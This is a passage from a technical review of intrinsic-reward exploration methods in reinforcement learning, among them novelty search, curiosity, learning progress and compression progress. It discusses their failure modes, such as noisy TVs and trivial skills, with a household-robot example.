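They proved that the mixture's entropy comes within ε of the maximum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds grows in proportion to S/ε², where S is the number of states.

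In the robot's house, visiting states evenly again favours the panel. A kitchen with 1,000 states can contribute about 10 bits of entropy, while the panel's 20 switches can contribute one bit each. The robot could therefore get two thirds of the maximum entropy without going into the kitchen. Hazan and colleagues' method can instead aim for a distribution that the designer chooses, but then the designer has to specify which states matter. High entropy also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything. Viteri and colleagues give an example with three states in which every entropy-maximising policy settles in a state that is random and uninformative.

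### Novelty search and stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, look for novelty in whole behaviours instead of single states. Their method, novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution. It starts with a population of small neural networks, each of which can control a simulated robot, and breeds new networks by altering and combining the ones with the highest scores. Usually the score measures how close a network came to some objective. In novelty search it measures how different the network's behaviour is from what has come before:

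1. Let each network control the robot for a fixed time, then write down a short description of what the robot did. In a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where it ended up.
2. Find the k most similar descriptions in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours. The network's score is its average distance from them, $\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$.
3. If the score is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
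4. Breed from the networks with the highest scores and repeat.

The robot had to reach a goal in mazes with dead ends near the goal. Novelty search used the goal only to decide when to stop. Lehman and Stanley compared it with evolution that rewarded ending close to the goal, and with evolution that picked parents at random.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved by random selection |
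|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search also needed only about a third as many trials as rewarding closeness.

Lehman and Stanley explain the results with stepping stones, behaviours that lead to a solution without looking like progress towards it. To escape a woven finger trap, for example, one has to push one's fingers further in. An objective penalises that step, but novelty search keeps any new behaviour as a possible starting point. They also tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot, where falling over in a new way counted as much as taking a step. Once the easy ways of falling were familiar, a network had to keep the robot upright to do anything new. The robots walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with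 2.88 metres when evolution rewarded distance.

This seems to suit an agent without a goal, since it can't know which stepping stones it will need. But the method depends on new outcomes requiring new skills, as the last row of the table shows. With two walls gone, a robot could end up somewhere new just by leaving the maze at a slightly different angle, so it no longer had to learn to get around walls. The switch panel would have a similar effect in the house, because each new pattern is a new outcome, and after the first few it takes no new skill to produce one.

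### Rewarding surprise

The usual measure of surprise is prediction error, or how badly the agent's model predicted what it then observed. The agent learns a model f of what its actions do, and its reward is the squared error

$$r_t = \left\lVert f(s_t,a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here φ turns the next image into a list of features, so the agent doesn't have to predict every pixel. As the agent's predictions improve in one place, the reward there falls and it explores elsewhere.

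Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. The researchers withheld the end-of-game signal because agents could have used it to learn to stay alive, which is enough to score well in a game like *Breakout*.

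The agents learned to score points anyway. They beat random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned from the effects of their actions, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen, so an agent looking for surprise keeps the ball in play. Another agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies lasted so long that the game software broke down.

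Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the agents did worse than that. Burda and colleagues also point out that game designers lead players towards success by giving them new things to see on the way. The robot's house was not designed to guide exploration in this way.

Still, surprise handles the switches much better than counting does. Once the robot has learned that flipping a switch moves that switch and nothing else, it can predict even patterns it has never seen, so it gets almost no reward from the panel. But the house also has a screen of static, which is a problem for surprise.

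### Static and ignorance

Burda and colleagues built a similar problem into a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. An agent trained only on that reward never found it, but one that also earned a reward for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the reward consistently after much longer training.

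This is known as the noisy TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes it as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more experience can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much the agent learns. If the robot doesn't know whether a coin is fair, it can find out by tossing it many times, but even then it can't predict the next toss of a fair coin. Prediction error includes both kinds of uncertainty, so practice reduces only the part due to ignorance.

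In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured this problem on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error over the whole picture is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning that amount on every visit to the random half.

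After 35,000 steps, each agent's model was tested on how well it predicted the fixed pictures. An agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35. The agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11, no better than guessing grey for every pixel, because its reward had kept it away from the pictures it could have learned to predict. An agent with a bonus for visiting rarely visited cells also did worse than random movement, with an error of 5.59. This result is harder to explain, because the bonus didn't depend on the pictures.

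Even with the screen unplugged, the household robot could keep throwing rice on the floor and be surprised by where each grain landed. Burda and colleagues add that predictable events can also keep surprising an agent if its model is too simple to capture them or it can't see what causes them. Belikov considers agents prone to staring at noise when they are rewarded for novelty or prediction error, but not when they are rewarded for learning progress, which means reducing their errors.

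### What counts as new?

Whether static is novel depends on how the agent describes it. Two frames of static almost never match pixel for pixel, so an agent that counts exact images will treat each frame as new, while one that records only "static on the screen" will soon stop treating it as novel.

Bhaskara and Wang used their grid to test random network distillation, a method in which the agent trains one network to copy the outputs of another, random network that never changes. The copy is poor for unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as the novelty reward. With the same world and method, the final error on the fixed pictures was 2.22 when the networks received the coordinates of the agent's cell and 6.84 when they received the picture shown there.

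The switches show how much depends on this choice. Suppose they all start down, and the robot gets a count bonus for the state of the panel:

| What the robot records | Number of possible states | When it has seen them all |
|---|---|---|
| The position of each switch | 1,048,576 | After twelve days at one flip per second |
| How many switches are up | 21 | After 20 flips |
| Whether it has touched the switches | 2 | After one flip |

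With the first description, the robot can spend the week at the panel and keep finding something new, but with the last, it has nothing new to find there after flipping one switch. If it recorded only whether it had touched any food, it would have nothing new to find in the kitchen after picking up an egg. The choice of description implicitly ranks the possible goals, as the choice of features does in a linear world.

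There is no neutral description. If we count every possible likeness, treating any group of objects as a shared property, an egg has as much in common with a switch as with another egg. With four objects, for example, there are 16 possible groups, including the empty one, and any two of the objects appear together in exactly four of them.

Pseudo-counts don't avoid the choice either, because it is built into the density model. Suppose the model separately records how often each switch is up. After 2,000 random patterns, a pattern the robot has never made has a pseudo-count of about 100, because each of its twenty switch positions has occurred about 1,000 times. Its bonus is therefore only a tenth of the full amount. A model that recorded whole patterns instead would give it the full bonus.

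Other experiments have found the same sensitivity. *#Exploration* (2016) turns each image into a short binary code and counts codes instead of images. With 16 bits there are only 65,536 codes, so states that differ in important ways share one, and agents did worse. Longer codes lower the counts and so increase the bonuses, which can overwhelm the task reward. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a count bonus together with the task reward in small grid worlds. When agents received a compact code for the objects in view, they learned faster with the count bonus than with any of the other three intrinsic rewards tested. When they received images and counted hashed versions of them, they did poorly with the count bonus in most of the worlds.

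Describing behaviour in more detail doesn't always make novelty search worse. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's path through the hard maze with 400 numbers instead of two, and the search worked about as well as before. They think this is because their networks start simple and grow, so the search finds orderly behaviours before chaotic ones. When they described a robot only by its distance from the goal, the search did much worse, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so this description hid intermediate steps towards a solution.

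### Better descriptions

One reply is that the agent should learn its own description. The learned features in Burda and colleagues' study came from a network trained to predict which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. Such a network has little need to represent anything that the agent's actions don't affect, such as static that plays by itself. But the television in the maze changed when the agent acted, and it slowed down agents with learned features too. Like Bagaria and Schaul's test for control, these features would keep every switch on the panel.

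*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) proposes identifying which features made a state novel by comparing the most novel state in a stretch of experience with the most boring one. If the robot cracked an egg for the first time while switch 3 was up, it could adopt "cracked egg" as a goal and leave the switch out. However, if a rare switch pattern accounted for the novelty, the pattern would become the goal.

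Sometimes the designer knows a good description to use for measuring novelty. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), an agent exploring software gets novelty rewards based on code coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code have run. It gets no novelty reward for reaching a screen that looks different but runs only familiar code. An agent exploring a house can't use this measure, because a house has no such code.

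Lehman and Stanley suggest restricting novelty search with minimal criteria, so that a new behaviour earns credit only if it also meets some basic requirement. They compare this to natural evolution, in which organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. The robot, for example, might get credit only when it produced something edible, which would rule out the panel but also cleaning.

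Quality-diversity search goes beyond a minimum standard. It sorts solutions by kind and keeps the best one it has found of each, so the robot might end its week with the quickest way it has found to make each of many dishes. Lehman and Stanley report an early experiment in this direction, in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret combined novelty with closeness to the goal in the maze. Novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but the combination gave more exact solutions. This approach is difficult for an agent without a task, because the agent needs a measure of quality to pick the best solutions and a way of describing solutions to sort them by kind. If the robot treated each exact switch pattern as its own kind, it would finish with a large collection of well-made patterns.

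### A comparison from 2026

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Curiosity rewards, a family that includes prediction error and information gain, did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. In simulated bodies that could sense their own joints, many of the rewards prepared agents to do as well as agents trained on the task. In *Craftax*, the game of gathering and crafting, which the agents saw as images, the best result before any practice on the task was 51% of the task-trained agents' performance, and many rewards for entropy or skills gave no benefit.

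How states were described mattered here as well. Two of the entropy methods reward distance from familiar states but represent and sample those states differently. Across nine settings, one gained 25.8% on average and the other lost 1.7%.

In *Craftax*, the agent that scored best had first explored for five million steps without the game's own rewards, using a reward called Never Give Up. This reward multiplies two measures of novelty, how much the current state differs from the agent's recent states and how unfamiliar it is compared with everything the agent has seen. After another half a million steps of practice on the game's own rewards, the agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Counting its earlier exploration, the first agent therefore used more experience in total for this one task.

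## Does learning progress keep an agent off pointless targets?

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a screen of static because its errors there never fall. One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is how fast the agent's errors fall, or its success rises, on an activity. An agent rewarded this way practises whatever it is getting better at, so it has no reason to watch static or keep opening a door it has already mastered.

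Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls making this change himself. In 1990 he rewarded agents for prediction error, optimistically assuming that a predictor with large errors would soon improve. In 1991 he added a second model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, and rewarded the agent for the expected change. Noise kept producing large errors but hardly changed the predictor in the long run, so the second model could learn to expect little change from it.

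### Counting the bits saved

Schmidhuber later stated the idea in terms of compression. A compressor, in this sense, is a program that can regenerate the agent's history h, meaning everything it has observed and done. A good predictor makes a good compressor, because the agent only needs to store what it would have predicted wrongly. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits that learning saves:

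$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to describe the history h. Schmidhuber compares this number for the compressor the agent had before learning and for the improved one. He insists on using the same history for both, because otherwise the description would usually get longer as the agent saw more, which would hide the progress.

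Suppose the household robot flips switches 1,000 times and records the positions of all twenty switches after each flip, which takes 20,000 bits. It then learns that each flip moves only one switch. Because it has a record of its own actions, it can reconstruct all the positions from the starting pattern (20 bits) and the rule (perhaps 200 bits). Its reward is the 19,780 bits saved. It gets no reward for the next thousand flips, because its compressor already contains the rule.

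Schmidhuber calls something beautiful if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting only while that description is getting shorter. A room that is always dark already has a very short description, and the description of white noise can't be shortened, so both are boring. By the same reasoning, a listener should avoid both a song she has just heard ten times in a row and one so strange that she can't find any pattern in it.

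The reward takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to run both compressors on its whole history. It may also arrive long after the action that earned it.

### Where are errors falling fastest?

Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, describe a version that only needs a record of errors. The agent divides its possible situations and actions into regions. In each region R it compares its average prediction error over a recent stretch of attempts with the average over an earlier stretch:

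$$LP(R) = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}}(R) - \bar{e}_{\text{recent}}(R)$$

The robot usually acts in the region where it is making the most progress, but sometimes tries another. Measuring progress within each region prevents false progress. If the robot compared each error with the one before, whatever it was doing, it could get a reward just by turning from the static to a door it had mastered, because its error would fall without any learning.

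Here are invented errors for four activities in the house, averaged over blocks of ten attempts:

| Activity | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mastered door | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Latch | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Switches | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After twenty attempts at each, progress is 0.35 at the switches, 0.10 at the latch and zero elsewhere, so the robot goes to the switches. After ten more attempts, progress there has fallen to 0.04, so the robot moves to the latch, where progress rises to 0.20 and then 0.25. A robot that followed its largest error would also practise the latch at first. But after forty attempts its error there would drop below 0.50, and it would move to the static and stay there.

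Oudeyer and colleagues point out that an agent like this prefers moderately difficult activities, much as Berlyne described, without anyone having to define "moderate".

Noise can still look like progress. If the robot were guessing coin tosses in blocks of ten, its error rate would typically change by about 0.22 from one block to the next, almost as much as its largest improvement on the latch. Longer blocks reduce this problem, but then the robot takes longer to notice real progress.

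The same calculation works for success at goals, and researchers then call it competence progress. The difference matters because a robot might predict perfectly that its gripper will slip off the latch. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* suggests a version for agents that can adapt to a goal before they are tested on it. The 2026 paper scores a goal g by

$$\left|\,d(g;\pi_\tau) - d(g;\pi_{\tau-\Delta\tau})\,\right|$$

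where d measures performance after adapting, $\pi_\tau$ is the policy after training for a time τ, and Δτ is the interval between the two measurements. Because of the absolute value, a goal also scores highly if the agent is getting worse at it, which is useful when the agent has forgotten something or the world has changed. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for this form in general. It makes noise harder to ignore, though. For the coin tosses, rises and falls no longer cancel out, and the robot would see an average "progress" of about 0.18 per block for as long as it kept guessing.

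An agent can't measure progress on something it has never tried, so it needs another reason to try it. Belikov proposes starting an agent on a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and diversity before a second agent begins to set its goals. Measured progress also reflects only past learning, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how well it predicts future progress.

### A robot on a play mat

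In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested the regional method on a real four-legged robot. They put it on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. A second robot imitated any sound the first robot made while looking towards it. The first robot could turn its head, open and close its mouth, swing a leg and make sounds, but it had no information about what any of these actions would do.

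It typically began by moving at random, then tried all sorts of actions on the objects, and finally settled on the actions that suited each one. The order of the stages sometimes differed between runs, even with the same settings. In a later simulation that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, a learner with a model of the human vocal tract chose between copying adult sounds and experimenting alone, depending on which had brought more progress. At first it rarely copied, because adult speech was too difficult for it to make progress on. It copied more as its control of the vocal tract improved, as infants do.

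These experiments show that learning progress can lead an agent to learn things in a sensible order. They are weaker evidence that it leads the agent to things worth learning, because the researchers had put a few such things on the mat and given the agent movements suited to them.

### Fifteen rewards compared

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 intrinsic rewards in a much simpler setting. The agent had a few actions, each of which produced a number, and a separate learner for each action tried to predict the average of its numbers. There was no task reward. Linke and colleagues judged the agent by the learners' combined squared error. In one problem, the first action's number was constant, the next two actions' numbers varied randomly around a fixed average, and the fourth action's number drifted slowly. A good agent would soon leave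 the first three actions alone and keep checking the fourth.

Rewards for falling error did badly. When a target drifts, the agent has to keep learning just to stop its error from growing, so it may never see the error fall. The best results came from rewarding the amount of learning, measured by how far a learner's estimate w moved:

$$|w_{t+1} - w_t| = \alpha_t\,|\delta_t|$$

Here δ is the prediction error and α is the step size, the fraction of the error by which the learner corrects its estimate. If α stays at 0.1, a random number with a typical error of 1 moves the estimate by about 0.1 every time, and the agent keeps going back to it. Linke and colleagues therefore let each learner adjust its own step size, using an existing algorithm that shrank α towards zero when a target was unlearnable and raised it when successive errors had the same sign. The agent then chose the drifting number.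 In a harder problem, where the agent had to attend to three of eight numbers at different rates, it had the lowest error of all the agents tested.

So an agent can get past static only if its learners stop learning at the right time. But the comparison counts every prediction equally, useful or not. If the drifting number were the temperature of an empty cupboard, the reward that did best would keep the household robot checking it all week.

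### Do people follow progress?

If people follow learning progress, that would be some evidence that it is a useful guide. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. Of the four families of monsters, three had food preferences determined by visible features, with rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences. Participants made 15 guesses for each family, then 250 more in which they chose the family each time. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all the families and to expect a test, and let the other 186 choose as they liked.

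Participants who expected a test made 37% of their guesses on the random family, more than on any other. Those who didn't expect one made 23% of their guesses on the random family and 33% on the easiest. Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices with a weighted sum of their recent success rate and the recent change in that rate. In both groups, this model fitted more than 70% of people better than either measure alone. Of those who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates.

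This is evidence that people notice progress, but not that they generally pursue it. The average weight on progress was only about 0.07, and individual weights had a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many people must have had a negative weight. The difference in mastery also doesn't show that following progress helps, since people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

In another experiment with adults, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it, and chose the next one partly by expected progress and partly by novelty (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). The researchers then made a hide-and-seek game for four-year-olds (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 2024). In the 87 sessions analysed,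 children guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch characters whenever they liked. They tended to switch to characters that were less familiar or offered more expected progress, while the size of their errors didn't predict when they left a character. As a group, however, they didn't get better at guessing. The study measured progress from one guess to the next, so some of that progress may have been luck.

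Learning progress may not explain what people find interesting to watch. Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, asked 1,800 people to rate how interesting they found videos of simulated objects rolling, falling and colliding. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict such scenes and calculated the intrinsic rewards it would have earned from each video. Prediction error matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.36, although the ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.94. Learning progress correlated positively or negatively with the ratings, depending on how long the network had trained. Adding the number of collisions improved the predictions of the ratings more than adding any other measure did. These results don't support the learning progress account, but they don't refute it either,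 because the viewers weren't practising anything and the study measured the network's progress rather than theirs.

"Progress" can also refer to several different calculations. *The Curious U* describes it as an easily computed approximation to optimal learning, but notes that the theory doesn't specify one mechanism. If progress means learning per minute, people should be less curious about answers that take longer to get. But *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that expected effort makes no difference to curiosity.

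### A thousand easy skills

In the table of errors, the robot left the switches after thirty attempts because it treated the whole panel as one activity. Suppose instead that it measures competence progress and treats each pattern as a separate goal. In ten minutes it can go from always failing at a pattern to always succeeding, while the same improvement on the latch takes three hours, so it progresses 18 times as fast on the patterns. It could spend the whole week at the panel, master 1,008 patterns, and still have more than a million left. Using learning progress to choose goals rules out those that are impossible or already mastered, but it ranks the rest by how quickly the robot improves, and useful skills are often slow to learn.

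The panel soon stops yielding progress if the robot learns to set each switch, because new patterns then offer nothing to improve. But if the robot has to learn every pattern from scratch, each new one offers more progress, so we can't rely on trivia to stop yielding progress soon.

Some trivial facts have too little in common for even a good learner to exhaust them this way. For instance, the robot could memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, shuffle it and start again. An ideal compressor would get almost no reward from this, because it would store each order at first sight and have nothing left to improve. But a neural network that needs fifty looks to memorise a pack would make measurable progress after every shuffle. The drive is therefore least reliable in agents that learn slowly and generalise poorly.

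Schmidhuber recommends building the drive into agents. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. But memorising a pack of cards that the robot is about to shuffle helps with no later task, and it takes time the robot could have used to work on the latch.

### Random-looking data with a short explanation

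Even an enormous saving in bits can be worthless. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) presents a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk about pseudorandom generators, short programs that turn a small number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. With a 40-bit seed and a 2⁴⁰-bit string (about 137 gigabytes), an agent that has seen only the string must store all of it. If the agent then reads the seed, it can discard the string and keep only the seed and the generator.

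The agent would earn a reward of nearly 137 gigabytes for something most people would find very dull. A computer in the robot's house could supply such strings all week, each followed by its seed. Under the formula, this counts the same way as Newton's law of gravity, which also replaces a long record with a short rule.

Looks shows that the trick depends on how the agent scores programs and which programs it can find. If it scores them only by length and can find any program in a very broad class, it doesn't need to see the seed. It can store the first few digits of the string and write a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces them, so reading the seed later doesn't make the program any shorter.

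Schmidhuber also considers a cost that includes the running time τ:

$$C(p,h) = \ell(p) + \log \tau(p,h)$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. One bit of length then counts as much as a halving of the running time. Trying every seed is slow, but the logarithm keeps the charge for it small. Looks calculates that reading a seed of n bits then saves at most about log n bits, or roughly five in this example.

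An ideal agent is therefore safe from the trick, or nearly so. But a network trained to predict the next digit won't learn to search through all possible seeds, and no real machine could finish the search if the seed were long enough. Compression progress was meant for agents with limited computing power, and the trick works on those agents.

### Who sets the weights?

Looks proposes weighting progress by the importance of the data. If k stands for a kind of data, one way to write this is

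$$r = \sum_k w_k\left[C_k(p_{\text{old}}) - C_k(p_{\text{new}})\right]$$

The weight would be zero for pseudorandom strings and positive for things like pictures of faces or the knowledge in books. Looks concedes that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. It also seems closer to how people behave, since they care about faces and relationships from the start. Looks argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

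Weights can solve the problem of the thousand easy skills if the robot's designer chooses them well. Patterns give 18 times as much progress per hour as the latch, so the robot will prefer the latch only if a pattern has less than an eighteenth of the latch's weight. Choosing weights is easier than writing a full reward prior, because the designer can name subjects, such as food and tools, without listing jobs. A system called OMNI uses a language model to make this judgement instead.

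With broad weights, an agent can still spend its time learning trivia within the favoured subjects. A robot with a high weight on food could spend a morning learning how the seeds are arranged on every strawberry in the fridge. The designer could prevent this with finer weights that favour how food cooks over how it looks, but would then have to know more about what the owner will want.

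## Can an agent tell in advance where it will make progress?

Learning progress and compression progress both measure learning that has already happened. In the table of errors above, the household robot had to try each of four activities twenty times before it could compare them. It can't do that for a million switch patterns and a thousand dishes, so it needs a way to guess which ones it will improve at before it starts practicing.

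Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that interestingness should mean an agent's guess about whether it will make progress. People often call something interesting because they feel there is more to learn about it. An agent could likewise count an object as interesting if it expects that further effort will let it describe its experience more briefly.

One could train a second model to predict where an agent will make progress, but this is hard for three reasons. What is interesting changes as the agent learns. Each example of progress may require a whole round of training. And when an agent learns from many things at once, it is difficult to tell which of them caused the improvement. A more basic question to start with is therefore whether past progress predicts future progress at all.

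### Descriptions that take time to find

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The time-bounded version, $K^r(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that does this within r steps.

The first thousand decimal digits of π fill about 3,300 bits. With very little computing time, the shortest program that prints them is one that contains them all. With more time, a program of perhaps 500 bits can calculate them instead. A string's profile is the graph of $K^r(x)$ against r. For these digits, it starts near 3,300 and falls to about 500 once r is large enough for the calculation to finish. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call such a fall a drop. The profile of a string of coin tosses would almost certainly stay nearly flat.

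They judge a new object together with what the agent already knows. If B is the agent's compressed record of its experience and o is the new object, then x is B followed by o. A frame of static adds bits to x that no program can shorten. A sheet of wallpaper adds bits that a short program can generate, but it has no bearing on the rest of the record. The most interesting objects shorten the description of B, or become much shorter to describe because of B. Suppose the robot has turned the stove's knobs a hundred times and recorded which burner lit. A diagram of the stove would explain all hundred entries, although it would mean little to a robot that had never seen a stove.

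### The gap since the last drop

Herrmann and Schmidhuber work out the chance of another drop using a related curve that measures effort in bits instead of steps. They split a description into a model, which narrows x down to a set of possible strings, and an index, which picks x out of that set. If an extra bit of model only halves the set, the index gets one bit shorter and the total length stays the same, as happens when an agent memorises. At a drop, the index shrinks by more bits than the model gains, so the total length falls.

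Let m be the size of the model at the last drop, and t the size up to which the agent has looked since. They proved that

$$p(\text{another drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-m)}$$

so ten more bits without progress make another drop about 1,000 times less likely. The approximation omits a factor that may be as large as some fixed power of the length of x. For a record of 20,000 bits, the length itself is about 2¹⁴, so the formula means little until the gap is much longer than 14 bits.

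The proof works by counting strings. If the best description so far has k bits and the model accounts for m of them, the other k−m bits follow no pattern, so about $2^{k-m}$ strings fit. If another drop is still to come, the final model needs at least t bits. At most k−t bits can then be patternless, so only about $2^{k-t}$ strings fit. Dividing the second number by the first gives the formula.

This argument treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, as if a monkey had typed the agent's experience at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the length prior. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and the agent sees its output, so strings with short programs are more likely. The chance of another drop still falls exponentially with the gap, but it is higher by a factor of about k−t−1. The expected progress is higher by a factor of about

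$$\tfrac{1}{4}(k-t-1)(k-t)$$

If k−t is 101, another drop is 100 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, and the expected progress is 2,525 times as large.

Expected progress is much higher under the algorithmic prior because drops are larger as well as more likely. Few strings have a large drop ahead of them, so under the length prior the next drop saves only about 2 bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, each of those strings is more probable because its program is shorter, which offsets their rarity. Drops of every possible size are then about equally likely, and the average drop saves about 50 bits in the example.

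A third prior, the speed prior, also makes a string less likely if its program takes long to run. Under this prior, the chance of another drop is close to zero. So whether an agent should expect more progress depends heavily on what kind of world it thinks it is in, and it can't settle that from the profile alone.

The gap is measured in bits rather than ordinary time. A gap of t bits corresponds to the largest number of steps that any t-bit program can run before it stops, which grows faster than any computable function of t. Measuring the gap this way makes the theorem independent of the choice of computer, but most of the running times are far too long for any real machine.

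### Running every short program

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three very simple computers with realistic running times. A tag system deletes letters from the front of a word and adds others to the end, according to fixed rules. Rule 110 updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, and the researchers left out the one that reads input.

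| System | Largest programs | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tag system | Rules with a combined length of 13 | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Starting pattern of 25 bits | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

They ran every program up to these sizes for at most 100,000 steps. They could draw an output's profile when several programs with different running times produced it. In all three systems, the longer a description had gone without shrinking, the less it shrank afterwards on average. Expected progress was highest under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior gave less pessimistic results than it does in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

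The tests were exhaustive, but the programs were so small that a Brainfuck description could shrink by at most ten instructions. Running every program also finds every drop in length within the limits, while a neural network may miss most of them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the ideal curve.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, forecast the final error of real networks in 1,560 training runs of up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a forecast based on the run's history was 30.3% more accurate than assuming that the error would stay the same. After 48 passes, the two forecasts were about equally accurate.

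They also tried to predict how fast 42 small networks would learn a new task. Adding the history to measurements of the network's current state made the prediction 21.4% worse, but this result is very uncertain because there were only six test histories. Tracking past progress may therefore help an agent mostly early on, before its current performance is a good guide to where it will end up.

### Progress without a purpose

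A forecast based only on the profile ignores what the object is. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that an agent can take content into account by changing its prior. With experience, it could learn that noisy recordings stop yielding progress early, while mathematical proofs keep yielding it over long effort. This improves the forecast of how much the agent will learn, but doesn't help predict whether any task needs what it learns.

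They also suspect that some things yield almost endless progress, because each regularity an agent discovers leads to more puzzles. A long history of progress may then predict further progress better than the time since the last drop. Their examples include the weather, living things, the Mandelbrot set (a fractal), and Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules). If the screen in the robot's house showed the Game of Life instead of static, the robot could correctly predict a week of discoveries from watching it, and so never enter the kitchen.

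An agent that makes its own puzzles has the opposite problem. In *Position*, an earlier version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn that artificial data may yield some progress at first and then nothing more. An agent that judged by its recent progress would expect more just before the progress ran out.

A designer could combine the forecast with the weights Looks proposed, so that the robot would seek future progress on food more than on fractals. The designer would still have to choose the weights.

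### Goals that go better than expected

The forecasts so far concern what an agent can learn about an object. Gershman instead asks which goals it should choose, using a score that depends on the agent's own state. He calls such a score a subjective function and lists five criteria for a good one:

- It should lead the agent to cover many goals, without cycling among a few.
- It should expand that coverage efficiently, favouring goals the agent can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them.
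- It should reuse calculations the agent already makes while pursuing a goal.
- The agent shouldn't be able to raise its score by deceiving itself, for instance by finding every state rewarding.
- It should not depend much on how the designer describes states, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

His candidate is expected prediction error. While the agent pursues a goal g, it keeps an estimate $\hat V_g(s)$ of the value of each state. At each step its prediction error is

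$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

which is positive when things go better than expected. The score for a goal is the discounted sum of these errors, averaged over what may happen when the agent starts from state s:

$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\delta_0 + \gamma\,\delta_1 + \gamma^2\,\delta_2 + \cdots\right] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

The sum telescopes. The estimate for the state at step 1 appears as $+\gamma\hat V_g(s_1)$ in the first error and as $-\gamma\hat V_g(s_1)$ in the discounted second error, so it cancels, as does every later estimate. This leaves only the rewards, which add up to the true value $V_g(s)$, and the initial estimate. The result requires the estimates to be bounded and to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent calculates the errors.

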